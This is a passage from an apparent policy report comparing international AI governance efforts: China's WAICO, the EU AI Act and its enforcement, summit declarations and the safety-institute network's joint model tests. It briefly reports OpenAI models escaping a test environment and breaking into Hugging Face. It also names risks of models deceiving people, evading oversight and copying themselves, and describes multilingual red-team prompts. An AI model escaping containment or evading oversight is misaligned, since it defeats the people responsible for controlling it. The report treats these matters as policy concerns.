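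At least seven BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have not. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic group, overlaps with WAICO even more. Of its ten members in 2025, all except India have signed.

The SCO's leaders have agreed to coordinate rules and technical standards for AI while respecting national sovereignty, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They made support for one another's investment projects voluntary. So governments that China meets regularly in other groups already supported much of WAICO's programme.

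### Where the members' interests diverge

India is the most important of the absent countries. It has a long-running border dispute with China and belongs to Pax Silica. BRICS and the SCO decide by consensus, so India can block proposals it dislikes, but it might not be able to do so in a new organisation that China proposed and hosts.

India also wants to develop its own AI. In March 2024 its government launched the IndiaAI Mission, which has 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) for computing power, data, skills and start-ups. The Daily Jagran describes India as favouring international cooperation on safety but preferring flexible governance to strict, uniform rules. WAICO's weak obligations would suit that preference, so rivalry with China probably explains India's absence better than disagreement about regulation does.

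Brazil signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, but the AI bill its Senate passed in December 2024 draws on a different model, sorting systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does. This creates no conflict while WAICO leaves regulation to its members. If the Council adopted standards incompatible with Brazilian law, Brazil would have to choose between its own safeguards and easier cooperation with China.

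Russia brings diplomatic weight but little AI capability, and American export controls largely cut it off from the most advanced chips. Its own AI law has been in force since 1 September 2026, and Klerk reports that Russia promotes its approach to governance through the UN dialogue, BRICS, the SCO and ASEAN. Russia and China both want to rely less on American technology, but Russia is likely to replace it mainly with Chinese technology.

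Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, only Kazakhstan is also a confirmed member of Pax Silica. Tokayev said in Shanghai that AI governance offered a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. If Washington sent the letter it drafted in August, he would have to choose between the two groups. Many governments seem willing to trade with both powers or join China in BRICS, but the two groups' memberships already overlap less than the UAE's or India's ties to both sides would suggest.

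### A fairer share or a vehicle for influence

China argues that WAICO is needed because developing countries have had too little say in how others build and govern AI. The UN's finding that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions supports this, and WAICO is open to any state. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai when he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Two members, Cambodia and Kazakhstan, have asked the organisation for computing power and a regional office respectively, but their requests do not show that WAICO will provide either.

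Critics see WAICO as an attempt to build institutions around China. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* describes the launch as a step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over digital rules. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, keeps its treaty records and is running it until the permanent structure is ready.

China and about 30 other countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba, had already founded an international mediation body in Hong Kong in May 2025 (Leung, 2025). All four later signed the WAICO agreement. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether it will bring real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Business Times argues that WAICO, even without formal authority, could shape how countries use AI.

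Both readings can be right, because a country can gain useful training and models while China gains influence over its choices. So far there is better evidence that China is central to WAICO than that it uses that position to impose rules. There is also little evidence that the organisation has made its members more capable. The choice of a Secretariat head and the Council's first technical standards will provide more evidence, especially if members want something that Beijing opposes.

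## The European Union

The European Union (EU) can fine a company for breaking its AI rules, which neither Pax Silica nor WAICO can do. Its AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without a vote in their national parliaments. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for AI systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications.

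### Rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty.

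Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", or risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach in a month. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model a systemic risk.

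The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before anyone has tested the model. But the threshold is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
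- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and its hardware from attack and theft

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The law therefore covers the risks that Pax Silica's texts omit.

These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a more detailed guide, described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the law by following the Code, while other companies must show it another way.

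In September 2026, the European Commission's AI code had 21 listed signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer was on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had already announced its refusal when the first companies signed.

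Chatham House calls the Code highly contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. This description is fair, but a company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the underlying law. Political pressure could do more damage by making the Commission reluctant to enforce that law.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. It now has four main powers, which a serious case would probably involve in this order:

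1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can order the provider to fix a problem, reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market.
4. It can impose a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is substantial but might still be less than the cost of delaying an important model. Having to withdraw from a market of about 450 million people is arguably the stronger threat.

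Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission began using them within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

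An incident that July had already shown how much the Commission depends on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

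In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, also covers an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to check these claims, so the remaining obstacle is probably a lack of expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and has a panel of 60 independent experts, but answering a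 company's technical claims about a frontier model may require many more full-time specialists.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but those for high-risk AI systems did not. The high-risk rules cover uses such as education, biometrics and migration, and AI in products such as machines and medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the part on AI became law on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

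| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

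The official explanation in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) is that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The same law relaxes some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure their staff have enough AI literacy, only to take measures to support it. A narrower definition of "safety component" also means fewer AI features in products will count as high-risk.

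Companies and governments had already been asking for a delay. Sweden's prime minister proposed a pause in June 2025. In July more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models, and in November France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the whole series of Omnibus laws as a response to EU leaders' calls for simpler legislation. Chatham House adds that the EU feared an American backlash and did not want to stifle growth.

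More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider Digital Omnibus, which also proposed changes to data protection, calling it an attack on fundamental rights. In Parliament, 423 members voted for the AI law, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The abstentions suggest many members disliked parts of the law but would not try to stop it.

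The supporters disagreed about details too. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in late April because of a dispute over AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product's own safety rules protect people equally well.

European companies got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties for models with systemic risk fall mainly on American developers. The official explanation, that standards were not ready, also fits, because the missing standards were for high-risk systems.

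Although the Omnibus temporarily weakened Europe's protection against harmful uses of AI, it gave the AI Office more power over the largest AI companies. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

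### How members weaken a binding law

In November 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France hoped to protect Mistral, and Germany had a promising developer in Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties.

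France, Germany and Italy had a strong position because of the EU's voting rules. At least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind. The three countries have about 47%, so they needed only one more government to block it.

The requirements look more like a compromise, although Chatham House concludes that French and German lobbying succeeded in weakening them. The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply, but the duties are binding and carry fines. Mistral and Aleph Alpha later signed the code.

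A member state can also weaken the Act by doing little to enforce it. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for most other AI systems. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 governments had told the Commission which national office would serve as the single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. A company could therefore have the same duties in two countries but face a working regulator in only one.

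Unlike a state in the simple model of coalitions, an EU government that dislikes the AI Act cannot leave it without also leaving the EU, and the single market is too valuable for that. Such a government has more to gain from seeking weaker rules, later dates or slow enforcement than from leaving. The single market can therefore keep membership stable while members' commitments weaken.

### Strong law, weak capability

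The EU regulates an industry that is mostly based elsewhere. Chatham House notes that critics accuse it of over-regulating without "skin in the game", since it has few frontier companies and little chip manufacturing. Even Mistral, its best-known developer of general-purpose models, is behind the frontier.

Money is a more convincing explanation for this gap than regulation. Regulation is unlikely to be the main reason, because the American developers that lead the market must follow the same rules when they sell in Europe. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects worldwide in 2026, and puts the budget for enforcing and implementing the AI Act at €1 billion.

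The EU's main response is public investment in computing. It is setting up AI Factories, which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one gigafactory could train a model at the 10²⁵ threshold in about three days. The plan could produce serious models, though €20 billion is less than 5% of what the cloud companies expected to spend in one year.

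More computing power in Europe would not make the EU independent. Nvidia would probably supply most of the chips, and the United States could restrict their export. Many European companies also rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold roughly 70% of Europe's cloud market. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes a European fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems and force a diplomatic agreement. An American order cut off Anthropic's foreign users in the same month the paper was written, which is some evidence for that fear.

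European governments could favour local suppliers when they buy AI services, but Scott and Pan judged in early 2026 that this was still more a risk for American companies than a reality. The EU's leverage through ASML is hard to use because the Dutch government decides most questions about the company's exports.

### A common market with several foreign policies

The EU's treaties give it control over trade but leave national security to each government. Chips and advanced models affect both, so it is often unclear who should speak for Europe. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on 25 June 2026, but only Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden are confirmed to have signed separately. France and Italy, two of the three countries that resisted the model rules in 2023, are not among them.

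The separate signatures may have practical value, since national governments control many of the ports, mines and security policies that matter to the coalition. But they also let American officials approach The Hague or Berlin if the Commission refuses a request. France and the Netherlands both oppose the American bill to restrict ASML's sales to China, so membership of Pax Silica does not predict an EU country's position when its own industry could lose money.

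Member states seem more united on safety. At the UN dialogue in July, the Commission's representative spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN. However, general support for a pact requires little of governments, so a proposal that threatened Mistral or ASML would better test their unity.

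### The Brussels effect

The EU can also influence AI abroad without getting other governments to sign an agreement. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to other countries. Foreign companies may follow the rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and foreign governments may copy the rules into their own laws.

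Anthropic plans to offer a tool that detects hidden marks in its models' text, and OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Readers anywhere can use a published summary, so the EU's rule on summaries has an effect outside Europe. Foreign companies could limit other changes to European users, however, and then the law would not change what they do elsewhere.

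Companies can also keep a product out of the EU. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based there from the licence for some of its Llama models, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. A company that gives its models away is more likely to do this than one that would lose paying customers.

The evidence from other governments is mixed.

| Country | Main rules | Similar to the EU | Different from the EU |
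|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses and very large models; labels on AI-generated content | Fines of at most 30 million won (less than €20,000), with a grace period of at least a year |
| Brazil | A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 | Risk categories, bans on some uses and fines linked to turnover | Payment to copyright holders for training data; no legal force from the Senate vote alone |
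| Britain | Existing regulators and laws; no general AI statute | Little, except that British companies must follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU | No general duties for developers of advanced models |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Government powers to investigate harmful uses | No fines; reliance on guidance and voluntary cooperation |

Brazil's bill is the best evidence for the Brussels effect because it shares the AI Act's basic structure. South Korea also seems to have borrowed from Europe, but it set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order and ten times the EU's. South Korea's low fines give a large company little financial reason to comply.

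Britain and Japan are evidence against the effect. Chatham House reports that the British government promised AI regulation but then focused on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment more closely with the United States. Japan chose a law that promotes AI and relies on companies to cooperate.

Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". This is right about binding duties to test advanced models, since Schwab and colleagues found none outside the EU in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. It is too strong if the effect includes companies' behaviour or the ideas in Brazil's bill.

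The EU's data-protection law spread more easily than the AI Act, partly because it gave foreign governments a reward for adopting similar rules. If the Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Japan obtained this status in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. The AI Act has no comparable reward, so a government that copies it takes on the cost of enforcement without gaining easier access to the European market.

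The Omnibus gives other governments another reason to wait. They cannot see how the main high-risk rules work in practice until at least December 2027, and Europe's request for more time makes it harder to argue that others should adopt those rules now.

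## Summit declarations and the network of AI safety institutes

International AI summits have produced declarations that cover far more countries than the EU's AI Act, but governments face no fines for ignoring them. Britain began the series in November 2023 with a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul, and France and then India hosted the next two. A smaller group of governments also agreed to work together on testing advanced models, and their institutes still meet.

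### Four declarations and their wording on danger

| Text | Who endorsed it | How it describes the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "severe risks", with examples |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the United States and Britain | No severe risk; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
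| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain and China | "potential security aspects" |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned that the most capable models could do great harm, either because people misuse them on purpose or because the models act against human intentions. They were especially worried about cyber security and biotechnology. They were much vaguer about their own duties, agreeing that each country would build its own policies and that their approaches might differ. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

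China signed the declaration but not *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a narrower text from the same summit. In it, leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recognised the importance of working together on tests. The United States and China therefore agreed that AI might be catastrophic, but they were not in the same group for testing it.

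The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) six months later. Ministers from a larger group of countries met the next day. Chinese representatives attended but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of countries that joined, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

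The ministers' text is the most precise of the four. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes two abilities that could make a model a severe risk:

- It could give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to develop, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

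The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. The press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government) presented this as the main result of the summit. The commitment was weaker than the headline. The ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

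Published counts of Paris signatories differ because governments could still sign after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the count on the day. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, including the Vatican.

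The Paris summit, hosted by France and India, prioritized access, openness and energy use. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) covers only civilian AI, like the earlier summit texts. The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain did not sign either, and a spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical detail on global governance. The two countries are therefore grouped together in a list of signatories, though they may have refused for nearly opposite reasons.

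Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The number of endorsing countries and organisations rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest official list, from the AI Impact Summit (2026), has 92.

The New Delhi text never uses the words "risk" or "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories at Bletchley considered it "especially urgent" to understand the dangers of AI better, whereas in the New Delhi text understanding the security of AI only "remains important". Most of that text concerns skills, energy, science and wider access. Natorski observes that international texts on AI usually balance opportunities against risks, citing the Bletchley Declaration as an example. His study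 ends in mid-2025, before the New Delhi summit, whose text covers the opportunities but omits most of the risks.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers also accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, the Emirati company G42 and Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. Zhipu accepted these commitments on severe risk although China's government did not join the ministers' agreement on the same subject.

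A company that signed had to do four main things:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and before release.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below it.
4. Publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit in February 2025.

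The last promise, to publish a safety framework, is the easiest to check. By March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All were among the 20 Seoul signatories, so 60% of signatories had published one at about the time of the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were among the eight signatories missing from the count. Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter requires such a framework and is backed by a law that provides for fines.

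It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the promise to hold back a dangerous model. The governments never supplied common thresholds, so each company sets its own and can change them. Outsiders would also need to know about models that a company has trained but not released. At the policy forum described by Tanner and colleagues, participants complained that they could see little of how frontier developers reduce risk internally, beyond published frameworks and the documents that accompany new models. One participant found this lack of visibility more alarming after OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that a published framework had not prevented.

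Most of the companies have thus produced the required document, though some did so late and others not at all. The public mostly has to take the companies' word that they have kept their other commitments. The newer company commitments from New Delhi are less demanding. They concern evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). A developer could supply plenty of that evidence without holding back any model.

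### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all member states, including the many that no summit host had invited. The organisers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first.

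Most governments at the UN represent countries with very little computing power, so they have good reason to ask for skills and infrastructure before they ask for rules on models they cannot build. Non-governmental contributors volunteered their views, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to do so. The ranking therefore reflects what organised groups wanted more than what the public wanted.

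Capacity and safety also overlap. A government that wants to test a model needs engineers, computing power and access to the developer, and the UN's scientific panel found that most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Paying for a testing laboratory in Nairobi would both build capacity and improve safety. The two aims conflict when governments have one budget for both, or when a country expects safety rules to delay its access to useful models.

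The powers with the most influence over AI also ranked their priorities differently. The American delegate, Katie Strickland of the White House's science office, spoke mainly about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and guaranteed access for developing countries, and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

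Some participants in the policy forum saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The scientific panel presented its report at the Dialogue but made no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. The second session, the last in the Dialogue's current mandate, is due in New York in May 2027.

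### Ten institutes under new names

In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders set out a shared ambition to connect AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, in an international network. They suggested that members might share information about models, monitor accidents, build tests together and exchange data.

The network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya, the only African member, had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Germany and Italy had also backed it, but the EU represents them in the network and they have no separate seats.

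The network has added no members since then. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026), from Britain's institute, lists the same ten members in July 2026. India is still not a member, although it hosted a summit whose declaration 90 countries endorsed. The network's membership has been far more stable than the list of countries endorsing summit declarations, which changes each time.

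The network and two of its member institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government) justifies the focus on measurement and evaluation by citing the pace of AI development and the need for public trust, which helps people adopt the technology.

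In the United States, the renamed bodies took on new aims. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that a related body, the former AI Safety Institute Consortium, will now also promote the use of American AI. Its six task groups still include one on risks and one on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

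CAISI's access to models has grown under its new name. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But its authority is less secure, because the June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, as Tanner and colleagues note. They could not tell whether the new system would use CAISI's tests or run separately.

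Several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is outside the network. It appeared in public at the time of the Paris summit as a counterpart to foreign institutes, and is more a group of existing organisations than a single government laboratory. In July 2026, at a UN summit in Geneva, another Chinese body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation resources. The ten institutes met in Seoul the same month, so two international efforts to agree on how to evaluate AI are now under way.

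### Testing the same model in several laboratories

Institutes can rely on one another's tests only if they get similar results when they test the same model. Members of the network ran three joint exercises to find out why results differ.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, in the version with 405 billion parameters | Academic knowledge, inventing facts that a supplied text does not contain, and multilingual ability | Several |
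| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Prompts designed to produce harmful answers | Ten: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu |
| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models, acting as agents | Leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Several, for the first two |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a pilot. They mainly learned that small differences in method can have a large effect on scores. A laboratory has to choose how to word each question, how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how strictly to mark them. Two teams can make reasonable choices and still publish different results for the same model.

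Singapore's institute led the second exercise. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to help with violent and non-violent crime, violate privacy or copyright, or abandon their safeguards under pressure. The answers were graded by another AI model and by people who spoke the language.

The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a good result in English was not enough to call a model safe in Telugu. The automatic judge's reliability also varied. If the judge makes more errors in Swahili than in French, part of the apparent gap between the two languages comes from the test itself. The teams concluded that they needed clearer instructions for human markers and translations adapted to local culture, since a literal translation of a question about an American social security number would test very little in Kenya.

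The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants cared more about problems in the method than about the models' scores, because results for agents are much harder to compare. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while one that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report about 67%. Both figures would be correct, but a government that saw only the second might think the risk was more than three times as high.

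The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every member of the network except the United States. Their wording allows for unlisted participants, so the omission is only weak evidence that the United States did not take part.

Several of these lessons reappear in the principles that members agreed after their San Diego meeting in December 2025. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including stating the purpose of a test in advance, reporting methods so others can repeat the work, checking transcripts for errors and testing in different languages. Evaluators should also publish the uncertainty in their results, which matters with small tests. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%, and a rival that passes 65 may be no better.

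The network turned these principles into its first guide for independent evaluators, completed around the time of its Seoul meeting in July 2026. The guide covers how to choose tests, which settings laboratories must match, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what records to keep. It builds on American guidance, which is some evidence that the United States still contributes to the network's technical work.

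Members of the network have not settled how much to disclose. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. But if laboratories withhold their most sensitive questions, others cannot fully check results on the most dangerous abilities. Members also failed to agree on how flexible a standard report should be. They are still working out how to test a complete AI product, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. France's institute suggests that evaluators with little money or time start by asking which decision a test would change.

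### Whether more members meant weaker promises

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of endorsing countries more than tripled and the language on severe risk disappeared. This fits what the coalition model predicts for large groups that offer no benefits exclusive to members. It is also consistent with Natorski's finding that multilateral work on AI produces soft-law commitments.

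The larger number of signatories only partly explains the weaker language. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. These governments had accepted stronger language before and could have insisted on it again. The network of institutes is a better comparison because it dropped "safety" from its name without any change in membership.

The change of government in Washington probably mattered more. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts under President Biden, refused to sign the Paris statement weeks after President Trump took office, and accepted a declaration in New Delhi that favours adoption and "industry-led voluntary measures". A host that wants both the United States and China to sign has to write a text that the less willing of the two will accept. France and India also had their own reasons to prefer access and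 growth. Four summits are too few to separate these causes cleanly.

The loss for safety was also smaller than the change in wording suggests. The most demanding promise, on thresholds for severe risk, failed at the next summit, when the group was still small. Governments that wanted common thresholds could have agreed on them without China, Russia or the 60 or so countries that arrived later.

### What technical cooperation has survived

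The Seoul ministers also made a less noticed promise that their institutes would share good practice and work together on testing guidelines. The institutes have kept this promise, although it took them two years. In that time, American policy changed, the Paris statement caused a row, and an American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's leading models. The American institute was still in the network when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (NIST), its parent agency had presented continued participation as a way to advance American interests.

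The G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process, is a similar example. Leaders in Seoul had supported the code. The system through which companies report on it was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it. Such work can continue for years without a leader's attention, as long as it costs little and does not embarrass anyone.

The network survived partly by concentrating on how to measure AI and leaving each government to decide what to do about the measurements, but this is also its weakness. The leaders' 2024 list of possible tasks also included monitoring accidents and sharing information about models' risks, and the network's published work contains much less of either. Agreement on method is still valuable, because governments that later want common limits will need results they can compare. Some of this knowledge has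 reached China without a shared institution. Participants in the policy forum noted that Chinese AI law now uses risk categories from the international scientific reports that followed Bletchley.

The institutes have not yet dealt with a case in which one member's results would stop another member's company from launching a product. If Britain's institute found that an American model had crossed a severe-risk threshold, it could tell CAISI and the developer, but no summit text would require either of them to delay the release.

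## Middle-power coalitions and the Paris Call

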